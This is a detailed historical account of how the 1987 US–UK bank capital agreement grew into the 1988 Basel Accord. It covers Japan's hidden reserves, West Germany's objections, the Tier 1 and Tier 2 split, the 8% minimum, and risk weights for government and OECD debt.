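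The Bank of England explained in *Convergence of capital adequacy in the UK and US* (1987), a notice it issued with the agreement, that the Americans would keep their ratios of capital to total assets alongside the new measure. Under those ratios, Bank A still needed as much capital against a Treasury bill as against a company loan, so the agreement could only partly correct the old bias against safe assets while both tests applied.

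### No common number

The two countries agreed on how to measure capital but not on how much banks must hold. In the joint paper, they said they intended to set and publish a common minimum. In a news release of 8 January, the Comptroller of the Currency, FDIC and Federal Reserve Board (1987) said that "such a minimum is not being established at this time". Regulators would also set a confidential ratio for each bank, which the Bank of England expected to be significantly higher than the published minimum in the great majority of cases.

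The regulators had a practical reason to wait, because they had not yet agreed how to count swaps and currency contracts and so could not calculate a full ratio for any large bank. Leaving the figure open also avoided the question of whose banks would have to raise money, which the Basel Committee had failed to settle. If the two countries had chosen 6%, for instance, Bank B would have had to raise another 1 of capital or cut its loans by about 17, while Bank A could have lent companies another 16 without raising any capital.

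Neither country had yet put the system into force. The Bank of England invited comments until 16 April 1987, and both sides intended to introduce the new rules as soon as possible afterwards. The Federal Reserve opened its consultation on 12 February with the press release *Board seeks public comment on proposed risk-based capital framework for banks* (1987). But the American agencies deferred final action until more countries had joined, according to Lichtenstein's *Introductory Note to the Basle Committee Paper on Proposals for International Convergence* (1988).

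That does not fit easily with Volcker's recollection that he and the British had decided to go ahead "not counting on the Europeans", knowing that the Europeans would probably have to come along. Both accounts may be right, since the two countries could have been willing to act alone in January and found by the spring that they did not need to. But nobody tested whether they would, and British participation had met only part of the American banks' objection.

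### Swaps and currency contracts

On 4 March 1987 the two central banks published a supplement on contracts linked to interest rates and exchange rates. A task force from the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller's office had been working on it since the autumn. The hard part was deciding how much a bank could lose if the other side of such a contract failed. The contract's current value understates the possible loss, because a new swap is usually worth about nothing to either side but may become valuable as interest rates move.

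According to the news report *U.S., Britain Agree Further Bank Capital Proposals*, the regulators proposed adding the contract's current value to an estimate of how much that value might change before the contract matured. For example, if a swap on a sum of 100 would cost a bank 1 to replace today, and the bank must allow 0.5 for later changes in value, the swap counts as a loan of 1.5. The bank then multiplies this amount by one of the five risk weights, depending on the other party, the time remaining and any recognised security or guarantee.

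The supplement did not cover spot currency deals, which normally settle within days, or contracts traded on futures and options exchanges. The regulators also wanted to encourage netting and were willing to change their proposals to take account of it. In netting, two parties combine many contracts into a single stream of payments. If one contract is worth 5 to a bank and another with the same party is worth 4 to that party, a valid netting agreement reduces the bank's exposure from 5 to 1.

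They said openly that they were determined to require capital for possible future losses but feared that "overly stringent capital requirements" might prevent American and British banks from pricing these contracts competitively. The agreement had removed much of that fear about competition between the two countries, but banks from Japan, Switzerland or West Germany could still offer the same swaps under different rules.

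### First reactions

The US and UK regulators had written their joint paper with other countries in mind from the start. Its opening paragraph gives the principal objective as convergence among "countries with major banking centres". The Bank of England hoped that other countries, "notably Japan" and the rest of the G10, would follow. The Bank also acknowledged drawing on two years of work in the Basel Committee.

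Other members of the Committee had reason to be angry. The United States and Britain had taken ideas developed in a group that worked by consensus, settled the details between themselves, and invited the rest to adopt the result. Volcker mentioned no protest when he recalled the episode two decades later. He said the Europeans had been "going slow" and wanted to do things their own way, and that publication put "enormous pressure" on them to join. But he was the one applying that pressure, and he had little reason to dwell on any resentment it caused.

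American bankers welcomed the beginning of an international system but immediately pointed to Japan's lower capital requirement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain, US chart regulations to ease risks in global banking*, published a week after the announcement, put the American requirement at 6% of assets and the Japanese one at about 2%. Kirk Willison, a spokesman for the American Bankers Association, told the paper that it cost a Japanese bank less to make a loan, and that American banks would lose out unless the standard covered the world market. American bankers were making this comparison even though the 2% figure exaggerates the difference in strength, because it evidently leaves out the Japanese banks' hidden reserves.

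Willison also complained that domestic savings institutions and finance companies, such as the lending arm of General Motors, competed with banks but would not have to meet the standard. An international agreement could not have settled that, even if every member of the Basel Committee had joined.

Hong Kong, then a British territory with its own banking supervisor, gave an early sign of how the agreement might spread. In a report covering 1986, the Hong Kong Commissioner of Banking promised to review local capital standards in light of the agreement, though neither the US nor the UK had formally required this. The Commissioner thought the agreement was important in itself, but expected it to matter much more if other authorities, particularly Japan's, joined.

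## How Japan was brought in, 1986 to 1987

American officials approached Japan before they announced the US–UK agreement. In November 1986, Gerald Corrigan, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked Toyoo Gyoten, the Ministry of Finance's vice minister for international finance, to send officials to New York to discuss how the United States and Japan might coordinate bank regulation. Three officials had dinner with Corrigan in early December. He told them that the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England would soon announce a joint approach to bank capital, and asked whether Japan might take part, but he did not describe the terms. The officials could not commit Japan on so little information, and went home to consult their colleagues and the banks.

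### Japan's guideline of May 1986

The Ministry had wanted stricter capital rules for years. In 1981 it tried to write a capital requirement into a new banking law. According to *国際制度による国内規制体系の転換*, a Japanese study by Yoshimoto (吉本) of why the accord left national regulators so much discretion, the banks had hoped to be allowed into the securities business and thought the Ministry was offering too little in return. They persuaded the governing Liberal Democratic Party to gut the provisions. They also allegedly paid 500 million yen to influential party members, on top of their usual contributions.

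In May 1986 the Ministry tried again through administrative guidance, which needed no legislation but carried no penalties. It asked every bank to hold capital of at least 4% of its total assets, without risk weights and without counting unrealised gains. A bank with branches abroad also had to reach 6% on a second test, which let it count 70% of the unrealised gains on its securities. Its risk-weighted overseas assets had to stay below 3.5 times its capital.

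The unrealised gains were the Japanese banks' hidden reserves. The banks had long held shares in their corporate customers and in one another, and usually recorded them at the price they had paid. If a bank had paid 5 for shares now worth 15, it had a hidden reserve of 10.

In March 1987 all thirteen of Japan's city banks, its big nationwide commercial banks, failed the 4% test and passed the 6% test. Dai-Ichi Kangyo, the largest bank in the world by assets, scored 2.87% on the first and 9.66% on the second. Over the next six months eight of the thirteen let their ratios on the 4% test fall further. The Ministry had no power to punish them.

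The 70% figure was a compromise. The banks had pressed to count more of the gains, while the Ministry had wanted to count less because it worried that banks would come to depend on unpredictable share prices. Under the US–UK agreement, none of the gains counted, so Japanese banks would have faced something close to the test that every city bank had failed.

### What the banks, the Ministry and the Bank of Japan wanted

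Japanese bankers believed they had enough capital to cover their losses. They attributed the foreign criticism to a "Japan-bashing mood" and suspected that the Americans and British wanted to slow their growth by taking away their funding-cost advantage. Mitsui Bank, whose president chaired the bankers' federation, sent a formal comment to the Ministry and to the American and British authorities. The bank argued that hidden reserves were large and had worked well as a buffer against loan losses, that Japanese banks took security for their loans, and that Japanese regulators continuously supervised the quality of their assets.

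Mitsui's argument about supervision was weak because Japanese banks were openly missing their own Ministry's main capital target. Its argument about hidden reserves was much stronger, and the banks made it their chief demand. They could not reject the proposal outright because they did too much business in New York and London.

The Ministry's position was more mixed. Its officials worried about banks that lent abroad at very thin margins and with little capital. They also doubted how well the banks could judge risk, because the government had long carried much of that risk for them by never letting a bank fail. An international rule might help the Ministry with a problem it had failed to solve at home, and some scholars explain the accord mainly this way. But the Ministry did not want Japanese banks to lose their place in international lending. According to Yoshimoto, it would not accept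 an agreement that suddenly slowed their expansion overseas. It also insisted on counting unrealised gains as capital.

The Bank of Japan had worked with the Ministry on the Basel Committee's earlier comparisons of capital. Yoshimoto reports that one Bank official, a deputy head of department on the negotiating team, raised doubts about Japan's case with the economist Yutaka Kosai. Japan was telling other countries not to worry because its banks' land was worth more than their accounts showed. The official wondered whether a central bank that urged restraint in lending at home should be making that argument. He was talking about land, but the same doubt applied to shares.

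### The dispute over hidden reserves

Japanese banks could point out that they had covered past loan losses with the profit from selling some of the shares they held. In that sense hidden reserves served as capital, and a rule that ignored them would understate how much a Japanese bank could lose before its depositors were in danger.

Foreign regulators had two main objections. First, outsiders could not check the reserves because, as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York explained, only the bank and its supervisor knew how large they were. Second, the gains might disappear before the bank needed them. A recession that makes borrowers default usually lowers share prices too, and if many banks sell shares at once to cover their losses, prices fall further. Equity that shareholders have paid in does not shrink just because the stock market falls.

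In April 1987 the Basel Committee took up the US–UK agreement as the basis for a wider one. Japan's representatives objected that it was unrealistic to exclude hidden reserves from capital when they had long paid for bad loans. American and British delegates replied that share prices were too volatile to count on, and the West Germans opposed any widening of the definition of capital. Japan was isolated, but it withheld its full commitment until the others gave way on hidden reserves.

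Japan had two lesser complaints. One concerned banks' holdings of each other's shares, which British regulators deducted from capital. Dai-Ichi Kangyo owned 3.4% of the Long-Term Credit Bank of Japan, which in turn owned 2.7% of Dai-Ichi Kangyo, and such links were common. The other concerned collateral, which Japanese banks took even from their strongest corporate customers. The Ministry wanted secured loans to carry a lower risk weight than unsecured ones. The January agreement gave both kinds of company loan a weight of 100%, unless government securities backed the loan.

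### Taylor's visit to Tokyo

In early June 1987 William Taylor, the Federal Reserve's director of supervision, led a delegation to Japan. The Ministry showed the Americans rough capital ratios it had calculated for the major banks of all three countries using the Americans' own formula. The British ratios were very high, the American ratios were in the middle and the Japanese ratios were very low.

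The Ministry then pointed to the credit ratings. Moody's, the American rating agency, gave its top grade of Aaa to nine Japanese banks that month, and the other large Japanese banks it rated were no more than two grades lower. J.P. Morgan also had an Aaa, but Citicorp was four grades below it, and BankAmerica had a speculative grade of Ba1. The Japanese asked how a formula could be sound if it ranked American banks above Japanese ones when investors thought the opposite.

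The comparison was weaker evidence against the formula than it looked. A credit rating measures how likely a bank's lenders are to be repaid, and Moody's and its competitors took account of the Japanese government's support, so even a bank with very little capital could get a high rating. The ratings were good evidence that Japanese banks could borrow cheaply, but not that they could absorb heavy losses on their own, which is what the capital ratio was supposed to measure. The ratings also did not always contradict the formula, since Barclays and National Westminster had high ratios and Aaa ratings.

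The argument still seems to have worked. Kosuke Nakahira, a former director of the Ministry's Banking Bureau, recalled in 1999 that the Americans came to understand Japan's point and dropped their blanket opposition. By the end of the visit, they had hinted that some of the gains would count, and the Japanese had said they would take part. Nakahira had reason to remember the meeting as a success for his side, but a Japanese newspaper also reported the American hint within weeks. The Americans had a practical reason to compromise too, because a standard that left Japan out would not satisfy their own banks.

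Some American bankers also saw merit in the Japanese case. Yoshimoto notes that in June John Reed, chairman of Citicorp, acknowledged how important hidden reserves were to Japanese banks. That month Japan told the Basel Committee that it could accept a common standard in principle, and the Committee agreed to divide capital into two classes. The stronger class, later called Tier 1, would consist of shareholders' equity and retained profit. Unrealised gains could go into the weaker class, Tier 2, so the Americans and the British could count some of the gains without treating them as equal to Tier 1 capital.

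### From 70% to 45%

The Ministry spent the summer trying to get Japan's banks to raise capital. One official said that better-capitalised banks would also strengthen Japan's position in the Basel talks. The banks took no part in the talks and relied on the Ministry for news, so officials could choose what to tell them. Officials privately warned bankers that the final terms might be severe. In August the Ministry announced that it would apply risk weights to domestic as well as overseas assets, and in September that it would lower its ceiling on overseas assets from 3.5 to 2.5 times capital. The Basel talks superseded both plans before they took effect.

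Raising capital was easy because Japanese share prices were climbing and banks could sell new shares on good terms. They began doing so on a large scale as early as April, and raised about 10 trillion yen from 1987 to 1989. But their assets grew about as fast as their capital, so the new capital did not yet make them much safer.

Rising share prices also made the banks more willing to compromise. The larger their gains, the smaller the percentage they needed to count. In August the bankers' federation stopped insisting on 70%, saying, "We can't accept zero, but we are flexible."

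American, British and Japanese regulators met in London on 13 September 1987 and agreed that banks could count 45% of their unrealised gains on securities towards capital, but only in Tier 2. The figure was based on Japanese tax, which took 50% to 60% of a bank's profit from selling shares and left it with 40% to 50%.

The tax argument justified a discount, but not a discount of any particular size. A bank that paid tax at 55% would keep 4.5 from a gain of 10, exactly the amount the rule let it count, with no margin for a fall in share prices. But a bank that sold shares to cover a loan loss might owe little tax, because it could deduct the loss from the profit if the tax authorities agreed. It would then keep most of the 10, and the discount would leave a wide margin for a fall in prices.

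Suppose a bank has equity of 4, unrealised gains of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100. On the Anglo-American view, its capital is 4. Under Japan's 70% rule, it is 11, with 4 from equity and 7 from gains. At 45%, the gains would be worth 4.5, but the accord does not let a bank count more Tier 2 capital than Tier 1, so the bank can count only 4 of its gains and its total capital is 8. The table shows its capital ratio under each rule as the gains shrink.

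| Unrealised gains | None counted (US and UK) | 70% counted (Japan) | 45% counted, in Tier 2 (compromise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4% | 11% | 8% |
| 4 | 4% | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| 0 | 4% | 4% | 4% |

With gains of 10, the bank exactly meets the 8% minimum that the accord later set. It also has 0.5 of discounted gains that it cannot count because it lacks the equity to match them. If it sells new shares for 0.5, its Tier 1 capital rises to 4.5 and it can count the remaining gains too, so its total capital rises by 1. A bank with large hidden reserves could therefore increase its regulatory capital by twice what it received for some of the shares it issued.

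A fall in the stock market can leave the same bank short of capital. If it paid 5 for shares that are now worth 15, a 40% drop in their price reduces their value to 9 and the gain to 4. The bank can then count only 1.8 of the gain as capital, and its ratio falls to 5.8%. To get back to 8%, it must either raise 2.2 by selling new shares while share prices are low or cut its weighted assets from 100 to 72.5. Japanese banks faced this choice when share prices collapsed after 1989.

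The Ministry may have been ready to concede more than the reduction from 70% to 45%. According to Yoshimoto, the banking magazine *Euromoney* reported that the Ministry had prepared two harsher compromises and that its negotiators were surprised when the 45% proposal passed easily. The large banks were broadly satisfied because share prices were so high that they expected to meet the new standard without much difficulty. Quillin, in a study of how Japan carried out the accord, argues that Japan contributed a good deal to the final text and that financial markets regarded it as a victory for Japanese banks.

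### The evidence for a market-access threat

Many scholars think Japan agreed because it feared losing access to the American and British markets. Genschel and Plümper write that the US–UK agreement carried an "implicit threat" that foreign banks might be allowed to operate in the two countries only if they met the new standard. They also describe a "tacit threat" by the Federal Reserve and the Bank of England to Japan in particular. Oatley and Nabors go further in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), arguing that the United States used its power over financial markets to remove the option of keeping the existing rules, and that Japan and the others agreed only after that.

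Losing either the London or the US market would have severely damaged Japanese banks' international business, and the banks reportedly took the danger seriously. In London they borrowed dollars from other banks and lent them to Japanese manufacturers. In the United States they had followed Japanese companies into California and were also lending to American companies.

But the banks could have been afraid without anyone threatening them. Genschel and Plümper quote no official making a threat, and name no bank that lost a licence or had to wait for one. They cite Kapstein's point that no international bank could do without the two markets, but that explains only why a threat would have worked. In the known accounts of the dinner in December 1986, Corrigan told the Japanese that an agreement was coming and asked about their participation. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York's article on the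 negotiations does not mention a threat either, though a central bank describing its own diplomacy would have had good reason to leave one out.

If the Federal Reserve had been using market access to put pressure on Japan, the likeliest place to find it would be in its decisions on applications by Japanese banks. American supervisors had long used their power to reject applications as a way of influencing their own banks. Three decisions on Japanese applications from 1986 and 1987 are on record:

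- On 19 February 1986, before the US–UK talks began, it approved an American subsidiary for Mitsubishi Trust, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Approval of application of Mitsubishi Trust and Banking Corporation* (1986).
- On 19 November 1986, the month Corrigan contacted Gyoten, it told Sumitomo Bank that a proposed investment in the Wall Street firm Goldman Sachs would be lawful, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Sumitomo Bank, Ltd., informed that its proposed nonvoting limited partnership investment* (1986). Sumitomo took a 12.5% stake but had to remain a passive investor.
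- On 17 July 1987, between the Tokyo and London meetings, it approved an American subsidiary for Sumitomo Trust over the dissent of one governor, Martha Seger, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Approval of application of Sumitomo Trust and Banking Co., Ltd* (1987).

These decisions are evidence against a general freeze on Japanese expansion. The July approval is the strongest evidence, because it came while the share of hidden reserves that would count as capital was still unsettled and the Federal Reserve had the most to gain from withholding approval. The decisions do not rule out quieter pressure, since an approval does not show how long a bank had waited or what officials had said about capital in the meantime. Japanese banks were regularly buying American financial firms in these years and often needed permission, so they could have concluded for themselves that weak capital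 might one day count against them.

The trade dispute with the United States probably made the Japanese government more cautious. Genschel and Plümper argue that the government, already caught in a "calamitous trade row", did not want a second conflict, over banking. This is plausible, and Japanese bankers connected the criticism of their capital with wider hostility to Japan. But Genschel and Plümper cite no Japanese official who gave trade as a reason for accepting the standard, and no American who offered to ease the trade dispute in return.

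The United States could not have shut out Japanese banks without hurting itself, because it relied heavily on foreign money. In a speech to New York bankers in January 1988, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, Corrigan estimated that foreign investors would have to add about $350 billion to their dollar assets by 1991, even if the American trade deficit had largely disappeared by then. Japan had a large trade surplus, so closing New York to its banks would have made that money harder to find. Delaying or refusing a few new applications would have done the United States much less harm, so Japanese banks had more reason to fear that than outright exclusion.

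## Bargaining in Basel, April 1987 to July 1988

The Basel Committee met at Gerzensee, a Swiss village near Bern, in April 1987 to consider the US–UK agreement. The disputes that followed included one over Japan's hidden reserves. Other members also had national rules to defend, and any of them could delay agreement on a text.

The EEC was meanwhile preparing its own standard. Seven of the Committee's twelve countries, including Britain, belonged to the EEC. By 1984 the EEC's advisory committee in Brussels had settled on a risk-weighted ratio, though not on a definition of capital. An EEC directive, unlike a Basel standard, would bind every member state by law. More than one central bank governor had asked Peter Cooke to keep the Brussels work in mind. Jacques Delors, president of the European Commission, complained to Cooke and to the press that Britain's deal with the Americans broke Community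 law.

The US–UK agreement was closer to the Committee's own work than the complaint suggests. On 13 January 1987, five days after the announcement, the Committee's secretariat compared the agreement with its own unfinished framework, in a note that Goodhart reproduces in his history of the Committee. The secretariat had sorted capital into five classes, from equity down to subordinated debt, but the members had never agreed how much of each a bank should hold. The two definitions of capital were close, except that the US–UK agreement was more generous about general loan-loss reserves and stricter about banks' holdings of each other's capital.

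### Why only common equity was acceptable to everyone

Ordinary shareholders' equity was the only form of capital that all twelve countries accepted, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Every other form had a weakness that only some supervisors would tolerate.

Preferred shares varied even within a single country. Only some had a repayment date, and an American bank could postpone the dividend but not cancel it. Subordinated debt usually came with conditions, and a bank that broke one might have to repay early, just when it was short of cash. British banks could revalue their premises at market prices and count the gain as capital, but the gain might vanish if property prices fell.

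Each country also protected the items its own banks relied on. American banks had large loan-loss reserves. American and British banks had issued a lot of subordinated debt, which West Germany, Italy and Japan did not recognise as capital. France wanted credit for a specifically French kind of revaluation reserve. Removing an item from the list could make a whole country's banks look weaker to investors.

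### West Germany's objections

West Germany had the strictest definition of capital, counting only equity and retained profit. The main exception was for cooperative banks, which could also count part of what their members would have to pay in if the bank failed, though the government was gradually reducing that part. After one bank failed in 1974 and another in 1983, West Germany amended its banking law in 1985 to limit a bank's lending to 18 times its capital, a minimum capital ratio of 5.56%.

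The German authorities had spent a decade negotiating these rules with the banks' associations and did not want to reopen them. They also expected to have more influence over a directive in Brussels than over a text in Basel.

The Germans were right that equity is safer, but a strict definition of capital also meant that their own banks would have to raise the least capital. Suppose a German bank has equity of 5 and a foreign rival has equity of 3 and subordinated debt of 3, each with weighted assets of 100. If the rule is 6% and subordinated debt counts, the rival passes and the German bank must raise 1 more. If the rule is 5% and only equity counts, the German bank passes and the rival must raise 2 more.

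At Gerzensee, the German delegates opposed counting hidden reserves, general loan-loss reserves or revaluation gains in the strongest class of capital. Goodhart concludes that much of a chairman's hard work on the Committee was reconciling the American and German positions with everyone else's.

### The two tiers

The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England responded by moving towards the definition under discussion in Brussels. At a meeting on 16–18 September, the Committee adopted what it called the Brussels formula for the two classes of capital it had agreed on in June. Tier 1 would contain only equity and disclosed reserves and make up at least half of a bank's capital. Tier 2 would contain most of the items the members could not agree on.

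The final text, the Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), lists five kinds of Tier 2 capital:

- retained profit that a bank has not disclosed but its supervisor accepts
- revaluation reserves, including 45% of unrealised gains on shares
- general loan-loss reserves
- hybrids of debt and equity that can absorb losses while the bank stays open
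- subordinated debt with an original maturity of more than five years, up to half the amount of Tier 1.

The Committee gave examples of acceptable hybrids from five countries: long-term preferred shares in Canada, two kinds of security in France, perpetual debt in Britain, mandatory convertible debt in the United States, and *Genussscheine*, or profit-participation certificates, in West Germany. The list included the West German instrument even though West Germany had wanted to count only core capital.

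The Federal Reserve conceded that general loan-loss reserves, which the US–UK agreement had let banks count without limit, would move to Tier 2, along with perpetual debt. In return, ordinary subordinated debt again counted toward the main ratio.

The accord could raise or lower a particular bank's capital ratio. Suppose a bank has weighted assets of 100, equity of 4, general loan-loss reserves of 1, perpetual debt of 2 and ordinary subordinated debt of 2. Under the US–UK agreement, its primary capital would be 7. Under the accord, it would have Tier 1 capital of 4 and could count 4 of its 5 in Tier 2 items, for a total of 8. Its ratio would rise from 7% to 8%, but its strongest capital would fall from 5 to 4 because the loan-loss reserves would move to Tier 2.

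National authorities could also leave out any Tier 2 item they disliked. A supervisor who left out all of them would give this bank a ratio of 4%, half what a more permissive supervisor would report. The two tiers made agreement possible by guaranteeing a common core, but they let countries differ over the other half.

### How West Germany came to accept

West Germany still refused to endorse the plan at the end of September 1987. France also held up agreement, but for nearly the opposite reason. It wanted the Committee to recognise more kinds of capital. The Basel Committee's *Proposals for international convergence of capital measurement and capital standards* (1987), the consultation draft of 10 December, noted that one unnamed country thought an international definition should cover core capital only.

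The German authorities also argued publicly, although the Committee usually worked in secret, that banks would be stronger only if their capital was of the highest quality. Cooke had to go back and forth between Karl Otto Pöhl, president of the Bundesbank (the German central bank), and Hans Tietmeyer at the finance ministry to keep them from blocking the accord. In a letter to the G10 governors in early July 1988, which Goodhart quotes, Cooke reported that the German delegation was "willing to put aside its reservations" if the text stated its view. The accord therefore includes a footnote in which one country says it will keep pressing for a stricter definition of capital.

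West Germany gained little from the footnote, but it also gave up little by accepting the accord. It could still exclude Tier 2 items at home and set a higher minimum. If it had blocked the accord, its banks would still have faced French and Japanese rivals with very little equity. Under the accord, those rivals would need Tier 1 capital of at least 4%.

### Loan-loss reserves after the provisions of 1987

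The treatment of loan-loss reserves became harder to settle during the talks because several large banks set aside big sums in 1987 against loans to developing countries. Supervisors disagreed about whether this money was free to cover losses on other loans.

The two texts could produce very different capital figures for the same bank. Suppose an American bank has weighted assets of 100, equity of 5 and general loan-loss reserves of 1. It expects trouble in Latin America, so it moves 2 from retained profit to general reserves, leaving equity of 3 and reserves of 3. Under the US–UK agreement, its capital stays at 6. The Basel Committee proposed counting general reserves only up to 1.25% of weighted assets, and under that cap the transfer would reduce the bank's capital from 6 to 4.25.

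Like the American and British regulators, the Committee could not always tell which reserves were truly general, and it promised a common definition by the end of 1990. The cap would apply only if the members failed to agree on that definition, and in exceptional cases they could temporarily let banks count up to 2%.

Other parts of the definition changed less, or were left to each country. The accord required banks to deduct goodwill, the amount by which the price of an acquired business exceeds the value of its identifiable net assets, but not other intangible assets. Bankers had objected that these, at least, were worth something.

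The Committee also decided against making all banks deduct their holdings of other banks' capital, though several members thought these holdings could spread trouble from one bank to the next. Such holdings were customary in some countries, and American banks were buying stakes in banks in other states, hoping Congress would relax the limits on interstate banking. Japan's banks owned a good deal of each other's stock, so Japan got most of what it wanted, although the Committee ruled out share swaps designed to inflate both banks' capital.

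### Where the 8% came from

The Committee had considered total capital ratios higher than 8%. Amrein, drawing on Drach's archival work, reports suggestions of 10% in 1985 and 9% in 1987. French and Japanese banks fell short of the levels under discussion.

In the autumn of 1987, while West Germany was holding out, Cooke proposed a minimum ratio of 8%, with half from each tier. Goodhart thinks the number "emerged naturally", because the Committee's studies showed that most banks already had ratios between 7% and 10%. Amrein calls it a compromise. Both explanations could be true, and under either one the minimum was based on what banks already held and what governments would accept, not on an estimate of how much a bank might lose in a crisis.

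The effect of the 8% minimum also depended on what counted as capital. The three largest German commercial banks had equity ratios of 5.9% (Deutsche), 4.8% (Dresdner) and 4.3% (Commerzbank) in 1988, although these figures may not have used the accord's risk weights. All three were above the 4% required for Tier 1, but if the German authorities kept refusing to count anything except equity, all three would be below 8% and would have to make up the difference with equity, while their rivals could use debt. West Germany therefore had a commercial reason, as well as a prudential one, to want a standard that counted only core capital.

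The members were still divided over the figure when they published the draft in December, and the Basel Committee as a whole endorsed none at that stage. Ten countries wanted to announce 8%, because banks could not judge the effect of the new system without a number to test it against. Two preferred to wait until banks had tried out the measurements. The Committee did not name the two, but they were most likely West Germany and France, which had both held up agreement that autumn.

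The Basel Committee decided in principle to set a higher minimum that some banks would need years to reach, rather than a low one that banks everywhere could meet at once. By July 1988 all twelve countries had accepted a minimum of 8%, to be reached by the end of 1992, with an interim target of 7.25% at the end of 1990.

The Basel Committee made the early stages easier by letting banks meet part of the Tier 1 requirement with Tier 2 items. At the end of 1990, a bank with weighted assets of 100 would need total capital of 7.25, but as little as about 3.25 of that could be true Tier 1 capital. Some members thought 5% was a reasonable first goal for the weakest banks. These concessions mattered most to countries whose banks were furthest below the standard, and did little harm to the others, since nobody had to lower an existing standard.

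Banks had six months to comment. According to the Basel Committee's *Outcome of the consultative process on proposals for international convergence*, a note of 11 July 1988, they broadly welcomed the plan, but many asked for changes to the definition of capital that would have weakened it. The Committee refused nearly all of these. It did allow preferred shares into Tier 1 if they had no repayment date and no right to recover missed dividends. It said this made explicit what the draft had implied, although a footnote to the draft's definition of core capital had expressly excluded preferred stock.

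### Government bonds, mortgages and credit lines

The weights caused less trouble than the definition of capital, partly because the Committee let countries differ. The American agencies had already disagreed over whether government bonds should carry a weight for interest rate risk, and several other members now raised the same issue. The Committee let each country choose a zero or low weight. The Federal Reserve proposed zero for Treasury securities maturing within 91 days and 10% for longer ones.

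The US–UK agreement gave home mortgages a risk weight of 100%. European supervisors pointed out that losses on these loans had been low in most countries, and the accord reduced the weight to 50%. The Americans had some sympathy for this argument but kept 100% in their own draft rules, because they did not want to favour one sector of the economy and because house prices could fall sharply in parts of the United States.

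West Germany reportedly also won a low weight for the *Pfandbrief*, a popular bond that German banks issue against mortgages and public-sector loans. The accord does not list it separately, though any claim on a bank in an industrial country carried a weight of only 20%. One country, probably West Germany, failed to get a lower weight for mortgages on other kinds of property, such as offices. It wanted the lower weight for loans of up to 60% of a property's value, the limit in German mortgage-bond law. The Committee recorded that country's disagreement in another footnote.

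On promises to lend, American bankers had three complaints about the January agreement:

- They wanted the capital charge to depend on how long a credit line still had to run, not on its original length. The Committee kept original length because it was simpler, with a temporary exception.
- They argued that a clause letting the bank withdraw if the customer's finances worsened should reduce the charge. Supervisors doubted it, since a customer usually sees trouble coming before the bank does and can draw the money first.
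- They objected to holding capital against unused credit cards, which a bank can cancel at any time. Here they succeeded.

The final rule was simpler than the Anglo-American one, but the capital charge rose more sharply at one year. An undrawn line of 100 to a company counted as 50 if its original maturity was over a year, and as nothing if it was a year or less. Under the US–UK agreement, a three-year line had counted as 25 and a one-year line as 10. A bank could now avoid the charge altogether by offering a line for 364 days and renewing it.

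For swaps and currency contracts, most members accepted the Anglo-American method of adding a contract's current value to an allowance for future changes. Some European members found this too complicated for banks that had few such contracts, so the Committee offered an alternative based only on the size and length of the contract. A new eighteen-month interest rate swap on 100 with no initial value would count as 0.5 under the first method and as 1 under the second. The Committee also halved the weight for companies on the other side of these contracts from 100% to 50%, after banks argued that these customers were safer than average.

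### Why loans to OECD governments needed no capital

The US–UK agreement had given nearly all foreign government debt the same 100% weight. In their January 1986 plan, the Americans had used the IMF's list of industrial countries to identify safer borrowers, but critics objected that the list measured economic development, not the ability to repay foreign debt.

No other way of sorting countries was much better. American examiners already rated countries for risk, but their ratings were confidential, and publishing them would have brought political pressure to change them. The Committee could also have penalised countries that had recently failed to pay their debts on time. But a country with a clean record might be heading for trouble, and one that had recovered would be officially labelled weak.

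In the December draft, most members therefore preferred to give a low weight to claims on a bank's own government and a 100% weight to claims on all foreign governments. Only two members wanted a favoured group of industrial countries, but the Committee adopted one seven months later. The group included full members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, and any country that had a special lending arrangement with the IMF linked to its General Arrangements to Borrow, a standing credit from the main industrial countries. In practice, the second criterion added Saudi Arabia. Claims on the central governments of countries in the group would carry a weight of zero, or a low weight where a country chose to allow for interest rate risk.

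The members changed their minds largely because of the EEC, which was committed to treating claims on all its members' governments as if they were domestic. Under the December plan, a French bank could have lent 100 to the West German government without holding any capital against the loan, while an American bank would have needed 8 in capital. The French bank would also have needed 8 to lend the same amount to the United States, but nothing to lend it to Greece.

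The Committee had seen this problem in December but thought it would have little effect on banks' overall ratios, although the members outside the EEC disliked it. In the final text, it gave three reasons for the change. The first two came from banks, which had argued that the risk of lending abroad varied too much between countries to ignore, and that the December plan would discourage them from holding the bonds of major foreign governments as a reserve of liquid assets. The third, which the Committee called the most important, was the mismatch with the EEC. In its note to editors that week, it instead stressed requests from the banking associations of every G10 country.

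The Committee's archives support the explanation in the accord itself. *In the club* (Bruneau 2023) finds that the Committee created a group of favoured borrowers in response to the EEC's policy, which threatened Committee members outside the EEC. Those countries did not want their banks and public bodies penalised, or to lose the chance to borrow cheaply in foreign currencies later, even though most rarely did so at the time.

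The EEC's policy explains why there was a group, but not why it was the OECD. The Basel Committee's members had wavered between the OECD and a smaller group of the G10 and EEC countries. Bruneau argues that they chose the OECD because its members had the qualities that central bankers associated with a reliable borrower. If so, membership was a loose guide to reliability. The Committee had also considered using a list of countries that had rescheduled their debts, which would have placed Turkey beside Brazil and Mexico. Because Turkey belonged to the OECD, it got a risk weight of zero. The Committee itself acknowledged that the dividing line was "arbitrary".

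Countries outside the group got two concessions. Lending to their governments in local currency carried the same low weight as lending to OECD governments, provided the bank had also raised the money in that currency. Loans of up to a year to banks anywhere in the world carried a weight of 20%. The Committee said publicly that the 20% weight would keep interbank lending working smoothly, but Bruneau found that it was partly meant to soften objections from the countries left out.

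### How much of the Anglo-American text survived

The table compares the proposal by the Bank of England and Federal Reserve with the final accord.

| | US–UK agreement, January 1987 | Accord, July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest capital | Equity, retained profit and general loan-loss reserves | Equity and disclosed reserves (Tier 1) |
| Weaker capital | Perpetual debt and certain preferred shares, up to half of the stronger capital; ordinary subordinated debt only in a second ratio | Tier 2, up to the amount of Tier 1, including ordinary subordinated debt up to half of Tier 1 |
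| Hidden reserves | Gains on shares excluded | 45% of gains on shares, in Tier 2 |
| Risk weights | 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 100% | 0%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 100% |
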